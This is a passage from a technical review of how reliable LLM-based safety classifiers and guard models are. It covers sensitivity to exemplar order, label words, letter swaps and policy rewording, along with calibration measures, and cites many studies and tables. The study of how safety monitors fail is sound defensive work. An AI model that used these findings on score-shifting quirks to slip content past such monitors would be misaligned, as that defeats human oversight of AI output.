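Some of the measured instability comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on differently worded prompts and attributed much of the variation to rigid answer matching and to scoring by token probabilities, which can miss a correct answer phrased differently. They varied the prompt template but not the order of examples. A classifier that scores only "safe" and "unsafe" uses the kind of method they criticise, so the instability affects its actual verdicts even if the model's underlying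 judgement is steadier.

#### Where the exemplars go

Moving the whole block of examples can change verdicts too. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) kept five examples in a fixed order and moved the block between four places in the prompt. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) changed over 20% of the answers from Llama 3 3B and under 10% of those from the 70B version. Placing the examples after the text to be judged generally caused the most changes.

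This complicates Tillman and Mossing's cost-saving suggestion to put the text first and the policy question last. The conflict arises only when the prompt includes exemplars, because each policy's block of exemplars would then come after the text, in the least stable position. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing just the separator between exemplars shifted accuracy by up to 30 points.

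### Tests on hate speech

None of the tasks so far is a safety task, so applying these results to safety classifiers requires some extrapolation. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) ran the closest direct test, comparing zero-shot prompts with prompts containing 16 exemplars per label. Those prompts had 48 to 96 exemplars in total, well beyond few-shot. They ran each long prompt with three random seeds, which shows how much the results vary but can't separate the effect of which examples were chosen from the effect of their order.

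The table gives macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. Each cell shows the zero-shot score, then the lowest and highest scores with examples in the prompt.

| Model | Hateful, offensive or normal | Explicit, implicit or no hate | Six types of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50; 0.22–0.42 | 0.54; 0.17–0.34 | 0.42; 0.14–0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55; 0.47–0.60 | 0.60; 0.58–0.67 | 0.57; 0.30–0.51 |
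| GPT-5-chat | 0.56; 0.61–0.63 | 0.51; 0.54–0.65 | 0.58; 0.29–0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.54; 0.52–0.59 | 0.47; 0.54–0.60 | 0.49; 0.44–0.51 |

Of the models tested, GPT-5-chat varied least across seeds on the first task and most on the last, where its best and worst seeds were 0.22 apart. The full range is probably wider than three seeds can show. For GPT-4.1 on the first task, exemplars helped or hurt depending on the seed, so a developer who tried only one set could have reached either conclusion.

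GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.15 on six labels is about what random guessing would give, so the long prompt may have disrupted something more basic than the model's judgement of hate speech. All three tasks have more than two labels, and a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" may be more stable.

*On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) gives some further support from a related security task. It compared ways of choosing examples for a classifier that looks for security flaws in code, and random choice gave the most variable results. But low variance didn't always mean the classifier worked well. When the examples came from the model's earlier mistakes, Gemma and Qwen models flagged everything in one dataset, so their recall was 100% in every run.

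### Wrong labels and unbalanced sets

A wrong label in the prompt can mislead the classifier on every message it classifies. Results for GPT-J on posts from a white supremacist forum showed that the damage to hate speech detection can be severe. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) examined GPT-J's layers while the model performed several classification tasks, including hate speech detection, with wrongly labelled examples. The model gave better answers when all the layers after the 16th were switched off. This suggests that the middle layers had computed a more accurate answer, which the later layers changed to match the wrong labels.

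Adding correct exemplars may not fully undo the damage done by misleading ones. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading early examples continued to distort predictions in small transformers trained on toy regression problems, and that each further correct example helped less. If a prompt has only four exemplars, one wrong label means a quarter of them are mislabeled, so it's worth having a second person check them all.

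An uneven mix of labels seems to do less harm than Zhao and colleagues' results suggest. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) varied the mix of labels among eight exemplars across 197 two-label tasks, using Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The mix had little effect until one label had a single exemplar or none. Models trained to follow instructions were the least affected. A six-to-two split is therefore probably tolerable. Three "unsafe" exemplars and one "safe" may not be, despite having the same ratio, because the "safe" label then has only one exemplar.

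The over-flagging on ModerationBench probably came more from the close resemblance between the flagged exemplars and the new post than from the imbalance between flagged and safe exemplars. Flagged exemplars could outnumber safe ones by three to one, but that ratio did little damage in Reif and Schwartz's tests.

A balanced set of examples can still be a bad one. Reif and Schwartz compared five different sets of eight examples for each task. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged an F1 of 0.57 with the best set for each task and 0.36 with the worst. The bad sets tended to make the model accurate on one label and poor on the other, much as Lu and colleagues' bad orders did. In a safety classifier, this would mean either a high miss rate or a high false-positive rate, and a single accuracy figure might not show which.

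### Disagreement as a warning sign

Reordering the exemplars can also show which individual verdicts to distrust. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, defined the sensitivity of a prediction as the share of altered prompts that change it. If $f(x, \sigma)$ is the verdict on message $x$ with the exemplars in order $\sigma$, and $P$ is a set of other orders, then

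$$\text{sensitivity}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{\sigma' \in P} \mathbf{1}[f(x, \sigma') \neq f(x, \sigma)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose the message about the father's phone scores 0.31 with the original order, and 0.60, 0.14, 0.55 and 0.22 with four others. At a threshold of 0.5, two of the four reverse the verdict, and the sensitivity is 0.5.

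Chen and colleagues tested GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo on ten few-shot classification tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment and news by topic. Predictions that changed with the order of the examples were more often wrong. The average correlation between this sensitivity and accuracy was −0.40 for GPT-J and −0.35 for GPT-Neo, although it was close to zero on some tasks.

They then let the models decline to answer the most sensitive items. This beat declining the items with the least confident scores by 3.0 points for GPT-J and 1.4 for GPT-Neo, on a measure that averages F1 over different rates of declining. If reordering only added the same constant to every score, disagreement would occur only on items near the threshold, which a single score already identifies. The improvement suggests that reordering affects items differently and so provides some extra information.

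A safety system can use this signal by acting on unanimous verdicts and sending split ones to a human reviewer or a stronger model. This would miss two kinds of error. If the model misreads a message the same way under every order, for instance by mistaking an old instruction for consent, there is no disagreement to detect. A strongly biased classifier also looks stable because it gives the same label whatever the order. When Chen and colleagues corrected for label bias, measured sensitivity roughly doubled. They note that they found only a correlation, and their models are small and old, so it would be sensible to check on labelled safety data that split verdicts are less accurate before building a review queue around them.

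### Remedies and their cost

Choosing the exemplars carefully can reduce the bias without extra model calls. Reif and Schwartz's results favour at least two exemplars per label, and Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping exemplars with the same label lowers performance, so the labels should be mixed. Some bias will remain, because one label has to come last. The original prompt about locked phones alternates its labels but ends on "safe", which may push its scores down slightly.

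The developer can deal with this more directly by running each message through several orders and averaging the scores. The five scores above average 0.36, so the message passes at a threshold of 0.5, but the individual scores show that the decision was close. If the shifts from different orders are independent, averaging over $m$ orders divides the standard deviation of the average shift by $\sqrt{m}$, so five orders cut it by a little more than half. Reordering can't remove a bias that comes from the set itself, such as too many "unsafe" exemplars or a wrong label. To reduce that bias, the developer also needs to vary the exemplars across prompts.

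Averaging over five orders takes five calls per message. At the prices given earlier for Claude Haiku 5.5, moderating a billion short posts a month with a 400-token policy and four short exemplars costs about $53,000 in input tokens. Five orders would cost about $265,000 before any savings from caching. A cheaper version scores every message with one order and reruns only those that score near the threshold. If those make up 5% of traffic, four extra calls for each raise the average to 1.2 calls per message. However, a message whose first score is wrong and far from the threshold is never rerun. Two calls may be enough to cancel recency bias alone, one with a prompt whose last example is labeled "safe" and one with a prompt whose last example is labeled "unsafe".

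The other option is to test many orders once on labelled data and keep the best. In Li and colleagues' classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to get over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they could have picked with hindsight, and about 250 labelled items were enough to choose between them. This takes 4,000 to 8,000 calls, after which each message needs only one. The gain varies widely between models. On the encyclopedia task, the chosen order raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from an average of 33% to 64% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 77% to 80%, but it did not raise Gemma 7B's.

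The same approach works for choosing sets of examples. Zhang and colleagues found that picking the best of ten random sets raised GPT-2's average accuracy across four tasks from 59.6% to 72.5%. Comparing ten sets on 100 labelled items takes 1,000 calls.

When choosing a prompt for a safety classifier, the developer should compare recall and false-positive rates instead of accuracy, and include enough harmful items to measure recall. The final test should use separate data, because the chosen prompt's score on the selection data will slightly overstate its performance. Lu and colleagues found that good example orders don't carry over between models, and Li and colleagues found that they don't carry over between two sets of mathematics problems either, so the developer should repeat the comparison when the model changes or the policy changes substantially.

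The need for 250 labelled items also weakens the main advantage of prompting. Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer with even 100 labelled items could fine-tune a model instead. Lu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having the model write its own unlabelled test inputs and keeping the example orders that spread its answers most evenly across the labels. This improved accuracy by a relative 13% across 11 tasks. The method suits a safety classifier only if about half of the invented inputs are harmful, because otherwise an even spread of verdicts would be wrong.

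## How label words, answer format and policy wording change the verdict

A zero-shot classifier has no exemplars to reorder, but its verdict can still change when the developer rewords the policy or chooses different tokens for the two answers, even if the meaning stays the same. Few-shot classifiers have this problem in addition to order effects.

### The pull of the label word

The score compares the logits of two tokens, and these logits depend partly on the tokens themselves. Common tokens tend to get higher logits, which is why GPT-3 answered "book" so often. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) described a related problem in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Different wordings compete for probability, so a common wording of a worse answer can score higher than a rare wording of a better one. In a safety classifier, for example, "harmful" can take probability away from "unsafe", and the score doesn't include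 the probability of "harmful".

The label word's meaning also matters. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gave three small base models (models without instruction training) prompts with twelve exemplars and changed only the label words. In a task about animals and foods, the labels were nonsense like "foo" and "bar", rare words, the words "animal" and "food", or the same two words swapped. With meaningful labels, the exemplars contributed 2.7 to 2.9 to the logit margin for the right answer, and the word's own meaning contributed 2.2 to 2.7. These contributions normally add up to about 5, but they nearly cancel when the labels are swapped, which would explain the roughly 50% result for reversed sentiment labels in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*.

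A policy that bans investment advice under the label "unsafe" is a milder case of the same conflict. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" avoid the conflict, but then the model must track which letter means what.

Exemplars also strongly influence the form of the answer. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on few-shot prompts whose labels were nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the meaningful label "dog". So if the exemplars use "Unsafe" but the developer's code reads the probability of "unsafe", the score may compare two words that both received very little probability. When every exemplar had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less, which is a good reason never to use only violations as exemplars.

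### Swapping the letters

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested how much neutral letters matter in moderation. The prompts were zero-shot and offered two options, (A) to flag the content and (B) not to. Hu then exchanged the letters, and separately reworded the instruction while leaving the letters alone. The test covered four small open models from 2024 and three sets of about 200 items, each split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless:

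- XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous
- Ethics, which describes actions that are morally acceptable or not
- WildGuard, which includes attempts to trick a model into helping

Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Model | Test set | Original | Letters swapped | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | 97%, 0% | 33%, 3% | 49%, 1% |
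| | Ethics | 100%, 0% | 42%, 17% | 93%, 3% |
| | WildGuard | 68%, 21% | 36%, 12% | 45%, 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XSTest | 21%, 0% | 16%, 3% | 24%, 0% |
| | Ethics | 12%, 47% | 20%, 25% | 12%, 51% |
| | WildGuard | 12%, 27% | 6%, 33% | 13%, 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | XSTest | 34%, 0% | 14%, 0% | 35%, 0% |
| | Ethics | 26%, 6% | 4%, 46% | 30%, 6% |
| | WildGuard | 25%, 12% | 6%, 30% | 30%, 7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | XSTest | 9%, 16% | 5%, 25% | 14%, 4% |
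| | Ethics | 3%, 80% | 73%, 2% | 6%, 50% |
| | WildGuard | 5%, 33% | 31%, 9% | 17%, 24% |

Hu counts how often a model went from making more false positives than misses to making more misses than false positives, or the reverse. Swapping the letters caused this change in four of the twelve cells, all of them for Gemma and OLMo, and rewording caused it in one.

That count is crude because it ignores the size of each change. Llama on XSTest kept its direction under the swap, but its false-positive rate fell from 97% to 33%, which raised its accuracy from about 52% to 82%. The one reversal from rewording, OLMo on XSTest, was a much smaller change. Rewording also halved Llama's false positives on XSTest without counting as a reversal, so paraphrasing is less harmless than the count of eleven out of twelve suggests.

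OLMo classified about 60% of the Ethics examples correctly with either lettering, but it missed 80% of the immoral actions with one lettering and 2% with the other.

Most of these changes look like a constant added to the logit difference, because one error rate rose as the other fell. Llama on WildGuard is an exception, since both of its error rates fell when the letters changed. Shifting the threshold can't lower both, so the lettering also affected how well the model told harmful prompts from harmless ones. The direction of the change also varied by dataset. After the swap, OLMo flagged far more items on Ethics and WildGuard but slightly fewer on XSTest. The swap presumably changed the order of the options as well as their letters, so the test can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

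The obvious remedy is to ask twice, once with each lettering, and average the logit differences. Suppose the true difference for the message about the father's phone is −0.8, and the model leans towards "A" by 1.0. If "A" means unsafe, the difference becomes 0.2 and the score 0.55, so the classifier flags the message at a threshold of 0.5. If "B" means unsafe, the difference is −1.8 and the score 0.14. Averaging the two differences recovers the true value of −0.8. This method doubles the number of calls and cancels the lean only if the lean is equally strong both times.

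### Answers in other formats

Many classifiers return their verdict in a structured format such as JSON so that a program can read it, but sometimes the program can't read the answer. Hu's models wrote a readable answer in all but 2 of 8,388 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to do so in 4.6% of cases in one 2026 experiment on safety judgements. A filter needs a rule for unreadable answers. Treating them as "safe" lets harmful content through if it triggers one, and treating them as "unsafe" adds false positives unrelated to the content.

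Ratings may change more than choices when a prompt is reworded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models on the same items with two instructions that meant the same thing, though none of the tasks was about safety. Rewording changed the most verdicts when the models rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, roughly three times as many as on the next worst task. But coherence was still the worst task after the researchers collapsed the ratings to two values, so the vagueness of "coherence" may matter more than the scale. A reasoning classifier that writes a score from 0 to 100 could have the same problem if the prompt doesn't explain what a 60 means.

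### Whether training removes the bias

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether guard models also have such quirks. They gave six guard models from 2023 and 2024 two harmless user messages, one consisting of a single space and the other of the single word "unsafe".

When the message was only a space, WildGuard (a guard model related to the test set above) scored 0.005 and Llama Guard 2 scored 0.01, but Aegis-Guard-Defensive scored 0.71, high enough to flag an empty message. The word "unsafe" raised the first Llama Guard's score from 0.25 to 0.82 and Aegis-Guard-Permissive's from 0.47 to 0.84. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.47 on the word, close to an even split between safe and unsafe. Llama Guard 2 and WildGuard still classified the message as safe, at 0.17 and 0.08.

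Converting the scores back to logits shows that the word affected those last two models the most. It moved their logit differences by about 2.9, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 for the other four models. Their verdicts stayed "safe" only because their scores started so far from the threshold. One word surely has less effect in a long message than on its own, but a small shift would be enough to change the verdict on a borderline message.

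Llama Guard models also sometimes judged the user's request when told to judge the chatbot's reply. Liu and colleagues tested three versions by replacing every reply with a space, so only the requests differed. The average score was about 0.38 after harmless requests and between 0.71 and 0.84 after harmful ones.

Training does seem to make classifiers less sensitive to the choice of label words. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models to answer zero-shot classification prompts with "1" or "0", then asked for "yes" or "no" instead. Performance didn't change, and the trained models answered individual items more consistently across the two formats than the original models did. The same was true when they paraphrased the instructions. Liu and colleagues varied the text being judged, not the labels, so these results don't contradict theirs.

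However, a classifier can also be consistent across prompts because its answers no longer depend on the instructions in them. Martin and Roger saw some of this. After training on harmful requests, their model kept answering "yes" to harmful requests even when asked whether the user was French. Further training on general instructions largely fixed the problem.

### Rewording the policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, designed a test to distinguish classifiers that judge consistently from those that ignore changes in the policy. Their classifiers, apparently zero-shot, read a policy and the log of an AI agent's actions and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Some rewrites of the policy kept its meaning, which three annotators had to confirm. Others deliberately made a strict policy lenient, for instance by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant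 violations". Verdicts should stay the same after the first kind of rewrite and change after the second.

The researchers also ran the identical prompt three times at a temperature of 0, and GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts differed between runs in 6.8% of comparisons. Equivalent rewrites changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, which would have made it look like the least stable model, but subtracting the noise left only 1.1%. After the same correction, equivalent rewrites changed 3.5% of verdicts for DeepSeek V3.2, 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

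Moving the exceptions was especially risky. Taking them out of the individual rules and listing them at the start changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 6.4% of Haiku's, beyond the noise. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The classifier always labelled this unsafe under the original policy, but labelled it safe once an irrelevant exception moved to the front. Gemini was more sensitive to rearranged sentences, which changed 10.4% of its verdicts. Adding version numbers and committee notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe".

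In Weng and colleagues' results, switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. That is several times the effect of any rewrite that kept the policy's meaning. The classifiers clearly respond to the policy's meaning, and also a little to its layout. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the classifiers respond about as strongly to rewrites that keep the meaning as to rewrites that change it.

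A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave different verdicts on identical prompts in 6.3% of comparisons. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning caused no additional changes, but switching to the lenient policy changed 59% of its verdicts.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports much larger swings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged replies from six chatbots under twelve prompts built on one definition of harm, again apparently without exemplars. It labelled 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful under one prompt and 37.5% under another. Changing only the surface wording moved the figure by up to 20 percentage points. The consistently strictest set of wordings introduced the model as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the others used "senior AI safety evaluator" or something similar.

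Nearly all of the swing came from copyright, where the rate of harmful verdicts varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary at all. The prompts didn't specify whether a paraphrase of a song lyric counts as harmful, so the verdict could depend on their wording. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was right. Zhang also didn't check the twelve prompts for equivalence the way Weng and colleagues did, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies' results.

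### Long policies with exceptions

Real policies have many rules, and some of them modify others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models apply such policies when given them for the first time. The benchmark has 1,000 user-chatbot conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The first version has about 16 independent rules. The second has about 29 because it adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The third has about 33 and expresses everything in invented concepts, so that the model can't rely on prior notions of what is unsafe.

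The task is zero-shot, and the model has to list every rule the chatbot broke, typically five to seven. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score on a measure that gives credit for near misses. It produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases with the first version, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third. Claude Opus 4.7 produced more exact lists with the first and third versions, at 58.1% and 13.7%. These scores date from June 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

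The fall looks alarming, but an exact list gets harder to produce as the policy gets longer. If a model judges each of $n$ rules correctly with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability $a^n$. For GPT-5.5 this gives:

$$0.540^{1/16} \approx 0.96 \qquad 0.353^{1/29} \approx 0.96 \qquad 0.129^{1/33} \approx 0.94$$

The number of rules could therefore explain the whole drop from the first version to the second, but the invented concepts made individual judgements noticeably worse. Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. Language models wrote and labelled the benchmark, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with a little over 90% of it.

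Even so, exceptions became the main source of error for most models in the second version. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. With independent rules, models often matched keywords and blamed the chatbot for something it had only quoted or denied.

The researchers then had models judge one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and definitions already gathered. The table gives the share of exactly correct lists for GPT-5.5 and two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard model.

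| Model | Method | Independent rules | Exceptions added | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| | One rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

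When the policy had exceptions, the larger guard model was almost never right until it received each rule separately, together with that rule's exceptions. It then did better than GPT-5.5 did with the whole policy. The smaller models could evidently apply a rule once someone had grouped it with its exceptions, but couldn't find and combine the pieces themselves. A developer has to do that grouping only once, when writing the policy, but every conversation then needs one call per rule, or about 29 calls here.

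More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 with difficult policies. Raising its reasoning effort from low to very high increased its average matching score by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on policies with invented concepts, but made little difference on policies with independent rules. A filter that answers in a single token doesn't get this benefit.

SafePyramid is harder than most filtering, which only requires detecting whether a conversation broke any rule. A model that lists five of six violations would still block the conversation. The full list matters more for a monitor whose reviewers want to know what went wrong. GPT-5.5 also refused to answer in 7.9% of cases. The scores exclude these refusals, but a deployed classifier has to handle them.

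### A test for developers

A developer can test in an afternoon whether label words, answer format and policy wording change a classifier's verdicts. Counting the changed verdicts doesn't require correct labels for the messages, although those labels show which kind of error a change causes. A sample of 500 messages is enough to start with if a good share of them are harmful or borderline.

1. **Run the same prompt twice.** The share of verdicts that change is the classifier's own noise.
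2. **Change the labels.** With letters or digits, exchange them, and do the same in any exemplars. With words, replace "safe" and "unsafe" by "no" and "yes" under a question such as "Does this message break the policy?" Exchanging the words themselves would only test whether the model can ignore their meaning.
3. **Paraphrase the policy.** Include one version that moves the exceptions, and have a second person confirm that nothing else has changed.
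4. **Change the policy on purpose.** Make one rule stricter or more lenient. If the verdicts on the affected messages stay the same, the classifier isn't reading the policy, and its stability in the other runs means little.

Subtracting the noise from the share of changed verdicts in each run estimates the effect of the change being tested. If 10 of the 500 verdicts change when the same prompt runs again and 45 change when the letters swap, the swap accounts for about 35, or 7%. If 40 of the 45 went from unsafe to safe, the labels are shifting the scores, and averaging over both letter assignments or moving the threshold should help. If the changes go both ways, no single correction will fix them, and those messages are good candidates for human review.

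If a template swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no", the code has to translate each answer back before comparing verdicts. The first version of JudgeSense included such a template, which made every model look less stable than it was. When a classifier often disagrees with itself, subtracting that noise can also hide a real effect of wording, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference if a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

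The results apply only to the model and policy tested. Of the four small models Weng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by equivalent rewrites under the first policy and the most affected under the second. Different models also changed their verdicts on almost entirely different items, so knowing which items are fragile for one model helps little in predicting which are fragile for another.

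## How well the scores match the true error rate

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match the actual frequency of harm, so that 85% of the messages that score 0.85 are harmful. A developer can then treat the threshold as a probability. Without calibration, a score of 0.85 only ranks a message above one that scores 0.80. A classifier can be poorly calibrated even if it gives the same verdict every time.

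Researchers usually measure calibration through confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to its own verdict. With two labels, confidence is the larger of $s$ and $1-s$, so a score of 0.31 means a verdict of "safe" with a confidence of 0.69. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of verdicts $n_m$ in the bin:

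$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here is an example with 1,000 verdicts and three bins (studies typically use 10 or 15).

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

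The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.095. This classifier is overconfident, because its accuracy is below its confidence in every bin. An underconfident classifier could have the same ECE, since the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If half the messages in a test set are harmful, a classifier that scores every message 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. ECE also pools "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, so opposite errors in the same bin can cancel out. ECE depends on the test set's mix of messages too, so scores calibrated on a half-harmful test set will be too high in traffic where harm is rare.

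### Six general-purpose models on Safety-Flag

Hu's label-swap test used part of a larger benchmark, Safety-Flag, which measures calibration directly. Safety-Flag takes 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven public datasets. The datasets are XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, BeaverTails (chatbot replies with many kinds of harm), Aegis (user requests and conversations), ToxiChat (offensive dialogue) and ToxiGen (statements about social groups, often prejudiced but free of slurs). Each item keeps its original label.

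Under the zero-shot prompt, the model gives a letter for its verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Each verdict therefore has two measures of confidence. One is the token probability, renormalised over the two letters. The other is the model's written score, known as verbalised confidence, which Hu rescales to between 0 and 1.

The six general-purpose models in the table are open models from 2023 and 2024, an older generation. Hu leaves Qwen2.5 32B out of the official ranking because it ran only once and at mixed numerical precision.

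| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Overall error rate | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 9% | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 0.322 | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 0.464 | 0.368 | 0.189 |

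All six models were overconfident, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the five ranked ones ranged from 0.127 to 0.368. For Gemma and the two Qwen models, the ECE was almost the same as the error rate, which happens when a model is nearly 100% confident in almost every verdict, right or wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu tested for reference, showed the same pattern, with an error rate of 0.153 and an ECE of 0.146. With scores this extreme, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would change very few verdicts, and the useful differences are between scores like 0.999 and 0.99999.

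OLMo has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the ranked models, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. Its average confidence is only about 80%, so its many errors raise its ECE less than they would at higher confidence. A developer who chose a filter by ECE alone would pick OLMo, which misses more harmful items than any other ranked model.

#### Opposite directions of error

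Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a ToxiGen sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo fails in the opposite way, by passing harmful content, including a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

Llama was also better calibrated on harmful items, and OLMo on harmless ones. Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 0.310 and 0.063. Only about 52% of the items Llama flagged were harmful, and flagging at random on this test set would give 50%.

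These figures depend on both the model and the prompt. Swapping the two answer letters made Llama flag far fewer harmless items on XSTest, so some of its overconfidence in "unsafe" verdicts probably comes from a bias toward the letter A, which originally meant "flag". The figures also vary by type of content. OLMo's ECE was 0.039 on Aegis but 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items. An average over seven datasets is therefore a weak guide to calibration under any one developer's policy.

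Wrong labels in the datasets could make a model look overconfident when it was right. To check, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the original labels implies that they disputed roughly 5% to 7% of those labels, too few to explain most of the gap.

Training a model to reason before it answers may help. Hu also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. Its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version, and it had a false-positive rate of 17% and a miss rate of 21%. This was a single run of one model, and much of the improvement came from flagging fewer harmless items.

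#### Verbalised confidence

Verbalised confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six models, but it was worse at distinguishing wrong verdicts from right ones. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 8 out of 10 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to identify which verdicts are wrong.

Hu measured how well each score separates errors from correct verdicts by ranking the verdicts from most to least confident and calculating the error rate among the top 1%, the top 2% and so on. The average of these error rates, known as AURC (the area under the risk-coverage curve), is low if the errors are concentrated among the least confident verdicts. Token probability had a lower AURC than the ten-step scale for every model, with a small difference for Qwen2.5 7B (0.096 against 0.102) and a larger one for OLMo (0.246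 against 0.305). One likely reason is that a ten-step scale gives many verdicts the same score.

Hu also tried asking for five answers and counting how many agreed. This was worse than token probability at ranking errors for every model, and it costs five times as much. When a provider hides token probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4 mini, verbalised confidence is the cheapest signal left for choosing which verdicts a person should review.

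### Guard models, old and new

Fine-tuning a model on safety labels doesn't reliably fix its calibration. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets, apparently without exemplars in the prompts. The average expected calibration error (ECE) for user requests ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the first Llama Guard. The average for chatbot replies ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for a Llama 2 model built to judge whether attacks on chatbots had succeeded.

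Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 0.9. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge gave such high confidence less often. Calibration was often worse on jailbreak attempts, and it varied widely even on ordinary data. The first Llama Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.681 on the prompts from HarmBench. Every HarmBench prompt is a request for harmful output, so an ECE that high means the guard labeled most of them safe with high confidence.

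Newer guard models are not clearly better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared twelve existing guards with their own model, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows five of these thirteen models. The area under the precision-recall curve is calculated on six datasets, and the other two columns also include a seventh, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. It penalises confident errors heavily.

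| Guard model | Area under precision-recall curve | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (2024) | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 0.841 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (2025) | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard (2026) | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.33 |

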